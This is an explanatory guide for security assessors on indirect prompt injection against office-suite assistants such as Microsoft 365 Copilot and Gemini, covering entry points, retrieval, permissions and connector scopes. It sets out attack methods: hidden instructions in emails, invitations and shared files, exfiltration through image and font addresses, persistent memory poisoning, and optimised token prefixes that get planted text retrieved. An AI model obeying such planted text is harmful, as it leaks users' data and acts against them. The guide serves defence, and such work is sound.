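# AI assistants in office suites: prompt injection, permissions and the damage a hijacked assistant can do

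## What an office assistant can see and do, and how hidden instructions take it over

Office suites now include their makers' own AI assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace, and other assistants can be connected to them. These assistants answer questions from a user's email, files and calendar, and may also send messages, move files or book meetings. To be useful, an assistant has to read what other people have sent its user, including strangers. A stranger who plants instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document can sometimes redirect the assistant, which then follows the stranger's instructions with the user's access. The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to read, where data can go, and which actions it can take without approval.

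### One request from start to finish

When an employee types "summarise this week's messages about the merger" into Copilot, the assistant answers using a language model, a program that extends a stretch of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model holds no copy of the employee's mailbox, so other software has to find the relevant messages and supply them along with the question.

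According to Microsoft's training material, the app passes the question to Copilot, which searches for relevant material and adds the text it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The more general term is retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and copying passages into the model's input. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model, puts the output through security, compliance and privacy checks, sometimes runs further searches, and returns the answer to the app. The search can cover emails, files, chats and meetings, and Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* also lists the public web and anything the user attaches. For work data, Copilot can draw only on items that the employee could already open. Administrators call this a delegated permission, meaning access that an application uses on behalf of a signed-in user.

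The model's context is everything it receives for one answer: the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and the retrieved passages. Suppose the search returns ten messages from colleagues, one from the bank advising on the deal, and one from an unknown sender who put "merger" in the subject line. All twelve go into the context, whether or not the employee has opened them.

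The model can write a summary itself, but it cannot send one, because it only produces text. If an employee asks for a summary and adds "and send it to Anna", the model writes a tool call, which is a request that software carry out an operation, such as searching mail or sending a message. The software runs the operation and puts the result back into the context, where it can lead the model to make another tool call. For Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted a list of Microsoft 365 Copilot's tools. It included search tools and one that writes to assistant memory, the notes an assistant keeps and applies in later conversations. A connector lets the same model search or change data in another service through tool calls.

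### Assistants that answer and assistants that act

Copilot's ordinary chat mostly reads and answers. Users can control whether its answers draw on their work data with a switch called Work IQ, which is on by default for those with a Copilot add-on licence. Turning it off stops Copilot from searching the mailbox and the company's files, but web pages and attachments can still bring outsiders' text into the context.

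Copilot Cowork goes further. In *Copilot Cowork* (March 2026), Microsoft presented it as a way for Copilot to "take action, not just chat". Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork Following Successful Preview* (2026) reports that it was released worldwide in June. According to Microsoft's documentation from the preview period, Cowork can send, forward and delete email, schedule and decline meetings, post in Teams, move files between folders and run prompts on a schedule. Microsoft first tells users there that they approve each action, but further down it says that Cowork asks before "sensitive actions", with an option to remember an approval for the rest of the conversation. Which actions count as sensitive matters a good deal when the instructions come from a stranger. Users may also move from chat to Cowork without much thought, since Copilot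 can suggest the move and, according to Microsoft, transfers the task as soon as the user agrees.

Google's assistant could already take actions for users in 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks Gemini to delete every event on a Saturday, and Gemini finds three and asks for confirmation first. On 8 October 2026 Google announced a more independent Gemini agent that works in Gmail, Docs, Drive and Sheets and also connects to Slack and Microsoft 365 (CBS News, *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*, 2026). At launch, only enterprise customers in a private preview could use it (Sood, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, 2026). For a company that runs on Microsoft 365, this agent is a connected third-party product, so an assessor who examines only Copilot will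 miss it.

### Instructions hidden in the material

Besides a few lines about mergers, the message from the unknown address contains instructions for the assistant to look up the agreed price and put it into a web link in the summary. If the assistant does this as though the employee had asked, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The term covers any instructions placed in untrusted content that the assistant follows as if the user had given them. An assistant that is following such instructions is an injected assistant. Untrusted content is any text the assistant reads that someone other than the user or the organisation could have written.

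The injection is indirect because the attacker never interacts with the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the firm Preamble with finding prompt injection in May 2022, and Greshake and colleagues with describing the indirect form. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, where users trick a model into saying something its vendor forbids. Developers who make that mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor.

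EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, showed in 2025 that this works on shipped products. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December 2026, describes three more attack chains against Copilot. All are zero-click attacks, meaning that they need only ordinary use of the assistant. When an employee asks a normal question, Copilot processes the attacker's email while answering, and data leaks out. Microsoft had patched all three chains by mid-November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no affected customers. The chains are therefore evidence of what skilled testers can achieve, but not of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

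### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and the comparison is useful mainly for where it fails. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a surname field can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap in it, and the database treats anything that fills the gap as a value, so it only searches for a person whose surname matches what the visitor typed.

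This fix depends on the database handling commands and values differently. A language model has no such separation. It receives the vendor's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, and it processes them all the same way to predict what comes next. As David C puts it, inside the model there is only ever a next token. A developer can make an attack harder by putting markers around the email or training the model to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only shifts probabilities, so neither gives the guarantee that the database gives. Filters that try to catch injected text before the model reads it don't give that guarantee either.

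Having the model ignore everything in an email that looks like an instruction wouldn't help either, because real business mail is full of instructions. One of the ten messages from colleagues may well ask the employee to send the revised schedule to counsel by Thursday, and a good summary has to report that. This request differs from the stranger's in who wrote it and what that person is entitled to ask for, and the wording doesn't reliably show either.

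David C says prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and he calls the search for mitigations a vibrant area of research. Rehberger wrote in 2024 that no fix worked every time, and Willison said much the same in 2025. These views are not fully independent, since David C thanks Rehberger for discussions and cites Willison. Still, the ReLeak chains got past Microsoft's dedicated injection defences late in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine says the underlying fault is that Copilot does not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. An assessor should plan for some injections to succeed.

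### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

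No component had malfunctioned. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone else is called a confused deputy. Having the compiler check file names would not have worked, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and permits its use. Customers would give the compiler a key to their own output file, but could not give it one to the billing file because they would not have that key.

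An office assistant is in the compiler's position because it has the employee's access and takes in text from people who have none. David C thinks the two are alike except for one serious difference, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler because its programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, and could attach the right key to each. When a model writes a tool call, no line of code records whether the employee's question or a stranger's email caused it. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst, that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of the assistant's tools.

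It also matters whose permissions the assistant has. Google's new agent can work as a team member with its own identity, mailbox and storage instead of acting as a particular person, according to Infobae's *La IA Gemini de Google llega a Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Sheets* (2026). An attacker who hijacked it through prompt injection would then get access to whatever that identity can reach, which could be much less than a finance director's mailbox or more than any one team member can see.

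### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination that makes data theft possible the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. In the merger example, the colleagues' emails are the private data and the stranger's message is the untrusted content. Besides sending an email, the assistant can communicate externally by displaying an image from an outside web server, because the request for the image can carry the merger price in its address. A link that the employee clicks can do the same.

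Embrace The Red points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to private data and untrusted content by default, because the user's mail contains both. Vendors can therefore realistically limit only outside communication, and most fixes have done that. Researchers had found the flaw in a dozen or more products by mid-2025, and Willison says vendors usually responded by closing the particular path through which data escaped. The model remains as easy to redirect as before, so the protection lasts only until someone finds another path.

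A hijacked assistant can do more than steal data. Rehberger groups the effects of prompt injection under the three aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attacks on integrity and availability don't require a way to send data out. An email can make Copilot refuse to summarise it. It can also make Copilot show a false message to one chosen reader, because Copilot has access to its user's name and job title and the hidden instructions can depend on them. An assistant that can't send data out could still mislead a chief executive about a merger or, if it has the tools, delete a meeting.

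### Blast radius

A measure of the possible harm has to cover all of this. The blast radius of an assistant is everything an injected assistant could read, disclose, change or spread to before someone stops it. Four questions establish it:

1. What can it read? For the merger request, the answer is everything the employee can open, which is usually far more than twelve messages.
2. What can get out, and by which paths?
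3. What can it change, in mail, files, calendars and its own memory?
4. How long does the effect last, and how far does it travel? A message that an injected assistant posts in a Teams channel becomes material for the assistants of everyone in that channel.

Embrace The Red demonstrated attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, all since patched, that combined several of the assistant's abilities. In one, a user opened a Word document shared by an outsider and typed a greeting. Copilot searched the user's mail for a particular message and displayed a preview page, which requested a font from an outside server with the text of the message in the address. The same method might have leaked anything else the user could read. In another demonstration, the user asked for a summary of an uploaded document and then answered a harmless-looking question at the end of it. The answer triggered a write to Copilot's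 memory, and from then on Copilot leaked passwords that the user typed into new conversations, even though the document was no longer involved. The leak would have continued until someone cleared the memory by hand. It would have been difficult to find out when it began, because changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026.

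## Finding where outsiders' text enters

The attacks described so far began with an email, a shared Word document or an uploaded file. An office suite has several other places where an outsider can leave text that an assistant will later read. An assessor should list all the entry points first, because nobody protects or tests one that is missing from the list.

### Making the inventory

A list of the places where outsiders' text can enter starts with the admin console, which shows which sources the assistant may search and which connectors are on. Asking users what they show the assistant would miss a lot. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), Gemini draws on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive without the user pointing it to them. That includes files other people have shared with the user and any calendar event the user can view.

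For each source, the assessor then determines which outsiders can write to it, whether the user sees everything the model receives, and what makes the assistant read it.

| Entry point | Outsiders who can write to it | What the user may miss | What makes the assistant read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone who has the address | Text in the background colour, or the end of a long message | A mailbox search, or a request for a summary |
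| Email attachment | Anyone who has the address | Image metadata, speaker notes, distant spreadsheet cells | A search that covers attachments, or an upload by the user |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who has the address, unless settings restrict it | The rest of a description that the calendar cuts short | A question about the day's meetings |
| Shared document and its file name | Anyone who can share a file with the user or edit one the user can open | Hidden text, and whole files the user has never opened | A search of stored files, or use of the assistant inside the document |
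| Comment | Anyone with permission to comment, including guests | Resolved or collapsed comments | A question about the document, if the product passes comments to the model |
| Meeting transcript | Anyone who speaks in the meeting | Passages that nobody reads back | A request for a recap, or a search that covers meetings |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or post on it | Page code that the browser doesn't display | A web search, or a link from the user |
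| Connected service | Anyone who can write there, such as a customer filing a support ticket | Fields that the service's own screens leave out | A tool call through the connector |
| Link that loads a prompt | Anyone who can get the user to click | The prompt, buried in a long web address | The click |

Some of these answers depend on the product, and a harmless test can settle them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes one for email, in which the tester sends a distinctive phrase from an outside address and then asks Copilot about the message. The same method works for a comment, a speaker note, a file name or a sentence spoken in a meeting. If the phrase appears in an answer, outsiders' text can enter there. If it doesn't, the search may have returned other material, so it's worth asking again more directly.

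Attackers can hide instructions in text that the model reads but the user doesn't see. SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say* covers early tests by the security firm HiddenLayer. The researchers wrote instructions in the same colour as Gmail's background, and when asked for a summary, Gemini gave a false warning about a compromised password. They also hid instructions in a slide's speaker notes and in a file in a shared folder. The instructions in the shared file took over the summary of a different file. Google classified the Gmail and Slides findings as intended behaviour, but now says that Gemini may warn the user, leave out the malicious item or decline to answer when it detects an injection. HiddenLayer's injections may therefore fail today, but outsiders can still write in all of those places.

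A link that loads a prompt, as in the SearchLeak attack, needs separate treatment because it puts the outsider's text where the user's question normally goes. A defence that marks retrieved material as untrusted won't apply to it.

### The search has to select the planted text

A planted email can affect the assistant only if the user opens it with the assistant or attaches it to a question, or if a search selects it. In the merger example, the stranger put "merger" in the subject line to make a search more likely to select the email.

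Many retrieval systems compare meaning as well as words. An embedding model converts the question and each stored passage into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system scores a passage d against a question q by the cosine of the angle between their lists, (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖), and copies the K best-scoring passages into the model's context. The attacker's text is included only if fewer than K genuine passages score higher.

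Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how hard it is to get a malicious document retrieved. They chose 100 questions for each of 11 standard document collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million items. For every question, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Documents containing only malicious instructions never did. Most earlier studies placed the attack text directly in the model's context, so they showed only what happens after retrieval.

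The researchers then put a short string of tokens in front of the instructions, solely to get the document selected. Their program could send text to the embedding model and get the numbers back, but it had no access to the model's internals or to the other documents. It drew 5,000 random strings, usually ten tokens long, and scored each by how close it brought the document to the target question. It kept the best fifth, made their tokens more likely in the next draw, and repeated this for 30 rounds. With OpenAI's embedding model, this cost $0.21 per question.

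On seven of the 11 collections, five to ten tokens were enough to put the document in the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens for a success rate that was typically above 80%. Success depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. It is therefore easier to get a planted document into the top five for a question that few genuine messages answer than for one about a busy project.

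The team also ran the attack on a real mailbox from the Enron email archive, using an assistant built on GPT-4o that could search and send mail, list contacts and run code. The researchers had a language model write ten likely questions from the mailbox's history, then planted one email per question. The optimised emails reached the top five search results nearly every time, even though the assistant often reworded the question before searching. A much cruder method, pasting the expected question in front of the instructions, succeeded every time in three of the four attacks on the single assistant and 56% of the time in the fourth. An attacker targeting a mailbox may therefore need only a good guess at the question.

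The instructions in a selected email didn't always work. With the optimised emails, the assistant sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of runs, but it ran a malicious script in only 2% to 4%. When the researchers split the same work among several agents, the script ran and sent out private login keys in 72% to 80% of runs. They suggest that the agent running the code accepted the code because it came from another agent, and never saw the email it originated from.

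These figures don't transfer directly to Copilot or Gemini. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers tested only embedding search, without the keyword matching or second-stage re-sorting that other systems add. The attacker also needs a fair idea of which embedding model the target uses, because strings built for one small open model worked on OpenAI's only 10% of the time. But automatically rewording the user's question cut retrieval by less than 10% on most collections, and the attack recovered fully once the program optimised for several wordings at once. The ReLeak chains met the retrieval condition in Copilot itself. An assessor can treat the condition as an obstacle for the attacker, but shouldn't count it as a control.

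### What the victim has to do

Attacks also differ in what the victim must do. Zero-click attacks such as EchoLeak and ReLeak require only ordinary use of the assistant. One-click attacks require the user to follow a link, such as one that loads a prompt. Upload-triggered attacks require the user to give the assistant a particular file, as in the demonstration where a document planted a false memory in Copilot.

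Even a zero-click attack usually takes effect only after the user asks the assistant something. That is little protection when the trigger is a question people ask every morning, such as "what did I miss?" or "what's on today?" Planted text also stays in place, so each new question may trigger it. If an outsider sends the same message to 200 employees, and each has a 1% chance of asking a matching question on a given day, an average of two will ask one every day until someone removes the message. Text in a calendar invitation, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair used to hijack Gemini, can likewise take effect when someone asks about the day's meetings.

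Some features run without the user asking a question. In HiddenLayer's tests, Gemini tried to summarise a slide as soon as the user opened the side panel, and Copilot Cowork can run prompts on a schedule. According to Google's *Control Gemini sources for Workspace Studio flows*, Gemini can also use the data that starts an automated flow. If an outsider's email starts the flow, the outsider decides when Gemini reads it. The inventory should record these automatic triggers separately, since training users to be careful has no effect on them.

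### How planted instructions vary

Two attacks that use the same entry point can still need different defences. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, identify nine ways in which injections differ. Four concern delivery: whether the system trusts the source, whether the attack arrives in one piece or several, whether the user can see it, and whether a reader could understand it without decoding. The other five concern what the attacker wants:

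- whether the instructions wait for a condition, such as a certain question
- whether they try to change the assistant's memory or settings
- whether they relate to the subject the user asked about
- whether they add or change actions, or only alter the content of an answer or message
- whether they let the user's original task finish

The study is mainly a classification and doesn't rank the nine by how much they help an attacker. The researchers say difficulty depends on the application and on what its defences can inspect. For example, a human reader won't notice instructions in a web page's code, but a filter that scans the code will.

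One experiment shows that the way an attack is written can affect whether it succeeds. Researchers took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment, paired each with an attack, and ran them on the model GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then rewrote each attack so that it waited for a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Because all three properties changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered most, and with 40 cases on one model the percentage is rough.

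Adding the CaMeL defence, which separates planning from the processing of untrusted data, cut successful attacks to one, but the assistant completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, cut them to three and kept task completion at 90%. With MELON, which compares the assistant's behaviour with and without the user's task, eight attacks succeeded, one more than with no added defence.

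An attack that stays on topic is also hard for the user to notice. If the stranger's email makes Copilot report a lower merger price, the employee still gets the summary they asked for and sees no unexpected action. An assessor who tests only with instructions to do something unrelated to the task could easily get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for on-topic attacks.

### Keeping outside mail and invitations out of retrieval

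The most direct control is to stop the assistant from using outsiders' messages. Microsoft offers this for email through data loss prevention (DLP), a set of rules that control how its products handle data. According to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), an administrator can keep email from external domains out of Copilot's answers. The rule is off by default. It has been in preview since June 2026, and Microsoft has delayed general release to June 2027. It also covers agents built in Copilot Studio and published to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

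The rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list of domains, and it applies to both old and new messages. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested it, Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments, although the message was still in the inbox. On the merger question, the rule would exclude both the stranger's email and the one from the bank advising on the deal. Users may find a prompt they have used for months gives a different answer. Mail from sister companies with their own Microsoft 365 tenants also counts as external, even if the group has formally linked those tenants.

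One compromise is to apply the rule only to executives and other likely targets. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests doing this with an administrative unit, which limits a policy to certain accounts. But according to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units, so anyone planning this should first check that it works.

Other entry points remain open. Copilot still uses SharePoint and OneDrive, where an outsider's document may already be stored. Microsoft's description of the new rule mentions only email, and its older Copilot rules based on sensitivity labels don't cover calendar invitations, so an assessor should test invitations separately. For web pages, administrators can exclude up to 1,000 domains, according to Microsoft's *MC1411435* (2026). That helps against sites they already distrust, but an attacker can register a new domain.

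Google's main control over Gemini's sources applies to whole services, regardless of who sent a message. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains that an administrator can stop Gemini from searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat. Turning off Gmail blocks searches of colleagues' mail as well as strangers', and users may lose the AI Inbox. Without Calendar, Gemini might not be able to schedule events. Gemini can still use an item the user has open or refers to, so this setting doesn't stop an attack that begins when someone asks about a particular file.

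By default, Google Calendar automatically adds invitations from everyone, but users can limit this to senders they know. Known senders are people in the same company domain, the user's contacts and anyone the user has interacted with before, according to Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). An unknown sender's invitation still arrives by email, where Gemini may find it if Gmail is on as a source. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to restrict which options users can choose, according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding*. Brown University turned on the stricter option for everyone and let people opt out if it disrupted their work too much, according to its *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*.

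All these sender checks fail when the attacker writes from a trusted account. If an attacker takes over a colleague's mailbox, the attacker's messages come from the organisation's own domain and Copilot can use them as internal mail. A colleague who forwards a stranger's email creates the same problem, because the colleague is now the sender. If a supplier is compromised, Microsoft's rule still blocks its emails, but not the documents it puts in a shared folder. Google Calendar accepts the supplier's invitations if the user has dealt with it before. An organisation that made an exception for partners' mail, to get the bank's messages back into the merger summary, would also be relying on the security of every partner's mailbox.

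## Working out what the assistant can read

A hijacked assistant can leak only the data it can reach. After listing the ways an attacker could inject prompts, the assessor therefore needs to find out how much data each user's assistant can read. Microsoft and Google both say that their assistants can read only what the user can. This is a fair description of their built-in search, but few people know how much their own account can open, and products connected to the suite can have wider access.

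### How a search result reaches the model

When the employee asks about the merger, the suite starts from the account they signed in with. Copilot then uses Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs get data from Microsoft 365. A program that calls Graph must present an access token, which works as a digital pass. According to Microsoft's *Authentication and authorization basics*, the token carries details about the program and, if the program is acting for a user, about that user. Graph uses these details to check whether the program is authorized to make the request.

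Copilot then searches indexes that Microsoft has prepared in advance, so it doesn't have to open every file. Microsoft builds one index for the whole organisation from text-based files in SharePoint, its service for team sites and shared files. It builds another for each user from their mailbox and the documents they work with. Both support searching by meaning as well as by keyword, and administrators can't turn this off, although they can exclude individual sites.

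The organisation-wide index includes files that the employee has no right to open, so the software has to leave those out before it passes anything to the model. Microsoft describes the search as "security trimmed". A Microsoft developer blog shows how a company can build its own search of this type. A program reads each document and its access list, works out which people and groups can open it, and adds the result to the index. The index then filters each search by the searcher's permissions. The company has to keep the permission data current, or people who have lost access to a site may still find its files.

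Google's *Workspace Intelligence* describes a similar process for Gemini. The software plans which sources to search, searches again if the first results don't provide enough information, then scores and shortens the results. It also searches by meaning and ranks files higher if the user has just been working on them. Google applies the existing access lists throughout. Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) reports that all supported sources are on by default and that a change can take up to 48 hours to take effect. An assessor who switches off a source should therefore wait before measuring again.

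In both products, the permission check happens outside the model, so even if planted text makes the model search for payroll data, the search can't return a file that the user's account isn't allowed to open.

### Delegated and application permissions

Copilot acts on behalf of the user, so it can read only data that its own permissions cover and that the user can also access. In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission Files.Read.All, acting for a user called Tom, can read every file Tom can open and no others.

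With an application permission, the application signs in as itself rather than on behalf of a user, so Files.Read.All lets it read any file in the organisation. The delegated permission has the same name, so an assessor reviewing a product's permissions has to check the type as well. Only two senior administrator roles can grant application permissions for Graph. Users can often grant delegated permissions over their own data, unless the organisation's policy prevents it, so a company may have connected products that its security team has never looked at.

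If a stranger's email hijacks an assistant with delegated permissions, the stranger can reach one person's files. If the assistant has Files.Read.All as an application permission, the stranger can reach everyone's files, no matter whose question set off the attack, unless the developer has added further checks. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* tells developers never to use application-only access where users would normally sign in to manage their own resources. But an agent that sorts a whole department's mail overnight must run without a signed-in user, and Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* says delegated access is usually a poor choice for that kind of automation.

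Google Workspace has a comparable arrangement called domain-wide delegation, which can give one application access to every mailbox in the organisation. Enprivacy's *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, the setup guide for a product that reads Gmail, says the vendor avoids domain-wide delegation and has each mailbox owner grant access instead.

Application permissions can also be narrow. The Sites.Selected permission gives an application no access until an administrator grants it individual SharePoint sites. Microsoft also blocks some high-risk Graph permissions for agents that have their own identity in its directory. For any assistant that runs without a signed-in user, the assessor should therefore ask for the exact list of permissions and the sites or mailboxes they cover.

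### How one employee's reach grows

With delegated permissions, the harm depends largely on what the user can open. Users' access tends to grow over the years, because they gain it whenever they need it and rarely have a reason to give it up.

Much of this access comes through groups. If a site owner gives a group access to a site, everyone who joins the group later gets access too, usually without hearing about the site. Files normally inherit the permissions of the site they are in, so someone given access to the site for one document can open the others. When a project ends, its members join new groups, but often nobody removes them from the old ones. After ten years and a few changes of department, an ordinary employee may be able to open more files than a senior manager who joined last month.

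According to Microsoft, creating a link that works for everyone in the company doesn't add the file to the organisation-wide index. The file enters a user's own index only when that user follows the link. If 300 people click on a link shared in a busy chat, the document may be searchable for them, while the rest of the company could open it but won't find it by searching. An assessor who counts only the link's permissions will therefore overstate what Copilot can find today, but search results alone won't show what it could find once more people follow the link.

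Shared mailboxes, such as one for invoices or job applications, need a separate test. Microsoft's semantic index doesn't support them or mailboxes that a colleague has delegated to the user, but Copilot may have another way to read them. The distinctive-phrase test for entry points also works here if it is run from the account of someone with access to the mailbox. For other products connected through Graph, the permission names are a clue to what the product can read. By default, a permission with no suffix covers only data that the signed-in user owns, but a suffix such as "Shared" can change this.

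### A forgotten salary file

Suppose the personnel department set up a team site in 2021 to plan a reorganisation. Someone uploaded a Word document with a table of names and salaries. The operations managers had to comment on the plan, and the site owner gave access to the whole operations group because that was quicker than picking out the managers. The reorganisation ended, and nobody has visited the site since.

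In 2025 the employee from the merger example joined operations, and an administrator added them to the group. They could now open the salary document, but they had never heard of the site and had no link to it. In practice the file was private because nobody knew where it was.

The employee then has to write a job advertisement and asks Copilot what project managers at the company usually earn. The search looks for passages about pay, including ones that don't use the word "earn", and finds the 2021 document. The permission check runs from the employee to the operations group, then to the site and then to the file. Every step is valid, so the salary table goes into the model's context and may appear in the answer.

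The permission check may even have helped the file reach the top of the results. The company's other pay documents are probably in folders that only personnel staff can open, so trimming removes them from this employee's results and leaves few documents to rank above the forgotten file.

This might not happen if the site is excluded from search or if the semantic index, which finds files by meaning, doesn't support the file type. Microsoft lists Word, PowerPoint, PDF, OneNote and web pages as supported, but not Excel, so a spreadsheet might turn up only through a keyword search. Microsoft gives payroll, personnel and financial information as examples of data that might justify excluding a site from search.

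In this example, a colleague learns other people's salaries. If a stranger emails instructions for Copilot to look for salaries, Copilot runs the same search, and the stranger doesn't need to know that the site exists either.

### How much is overshared

Oversharing means that files or sites are open to more people than need them. Counting the people who can open a file is fairly easy, because the access list and group memberships are on record, but finding out who needs it is much harder. One substitute for need is actual use. The security firm Varonis, in *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool*, recommends reducing permissions to match actual use, and sells software that does so. Use is an imperfect measure, though, because an accountant may need a folder only for the yearly audit, and people sometimes open files they don't need out of curiosity.

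Sumability's *Copilot's Broad Access Raises Concerns for Microsoft 365 Data Security* says that, on average, 10% of the sensitive data in Microsoft 365 is open to all employees. It gives no sample or method for this figure, which is not an official statistic, so an assessor shouldn't use it to estimate a particular company's exposure. The figure also leaves out data open to a large department but not to everyone, as in the salary example.

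The organisation's own records are a better basis. Microsoft's SharePoint Advanced Management reports on overly permissive access lists and sharing links. Microsoft's Purview Data Security Posture Management for AI shows which files Copilot has referred to in its answers. Those answers only reflect what people have asked about so far, so Copilot may still be able to use a salary file that has never appeared in one.

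The assessor can also ask the assistant the same questions from a few different accounts, about salaries, passwords, contracts and complaints, and compare the sources it cites. The account of a new starter who belongs to no projects shows roughly what is open to everyone. The difference between that account and the account of someone with ten years' service shows how much access has built up.

The more people who can open a file, the more assistants an attacker could hijack to read it. Suppose n people can open a salary file, and each of their accounts has a probability p of being hijacked within a year by an attack that looks for salary data. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one assistant reads the file for an attacker is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that is about 0.5% for a file open to five people and about 86% for one open to 2,000. The value of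 p is invented, and real attacks aren't independent, since an email that works on one Copilot user will often work on others. The comparison still shows why an assessor should start with sensitive files that many people can open.

### What a connector is allowed to do

Connectors need their own check because they add permissions that the suite's administrators may not have set. Most use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application requests one or more scopes, each covering certain data and operations. The user sees the list and agrees, and the service then gives the application access within those scopes.

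Google publishes the scopes for Gmail, and Nylas, which sells email APIs to developers, matches several of them with permissions in Microsoft Graph. These are the nearest equivalents:

| What the assistant should do | Gmail scope | Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Write drafts | gmail.compose, which also allows sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which also allows reading, changing and deleting |
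| Send mail | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Label and organise mail | gmail.modify, which also allows reading and sending | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Control the whole mailbox | The full-access scope, which also allows permanent deletion | Mail.ReadWrite together with Mail.Send |

The row on drafts matters if a company wants an assistant that prepares replies and leaves the user to press "send". With Graph, the assistant can have permission to write drafts without permission to send them. Every Gmail scope that allows writing drafts also allows sending, so if the assistant has gmail.compose, only its own software stops it from sending a message.

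Reading has a similar problem. An assistant needs perhaps a dozen emails to summarise a week's messages about the merger. The narrowest Gmail scope that gives general access to message text, gmail.readonly, covers the whole mailbox, as Enprivacy acknowledges. The narrower gmail.metadata scope provides only headers and labels, which aren't enough for a summary. The vendor can promise to search only for certain messages, but that promise depends on its own software, and a hijacked assistant may well write a different search.

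Applications also ask for more than they need. A developer on the user forum of n8n, a tool for automating tasks across services, wanted only to send Gmail messages and manage a calendar. According to the developer's post, *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, Google's consent screen also listed permission to read, compose and modify mail and to control the full mailbox. In another thread, *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user who wanted read-only access found that the connection failed without the wider permissions. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login added them automatically, and suggested a custom login instead. These are individual reports, and n8n may have changed since, but they show that even a careful user can grant too much access.

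The extra permissions would let an attacker do much more harm. Suppose a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation hijacks the first developer's assistant. With the permissions the developer wanted, the assistant could read and change the calendar and send email, but it couldn't read any mail. With full mailbox access, it could also search years of correspondence and permanently delete messages.

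For each connector, the assessor should list the access it has alongside the access the task needs. The consent screen or admin console shows what the connector has. Finding out what the task needs usually takes a conversation with whoever asked for the connector.

### What the vendors' assurance is worth

Microsoft tells customers that Copilot only shows users data for which they have "at least view permissions". It repeated this in guidance updated on 18 August 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Google similarly says that "if a user cannot search for a file organically, the AI cannot see it".

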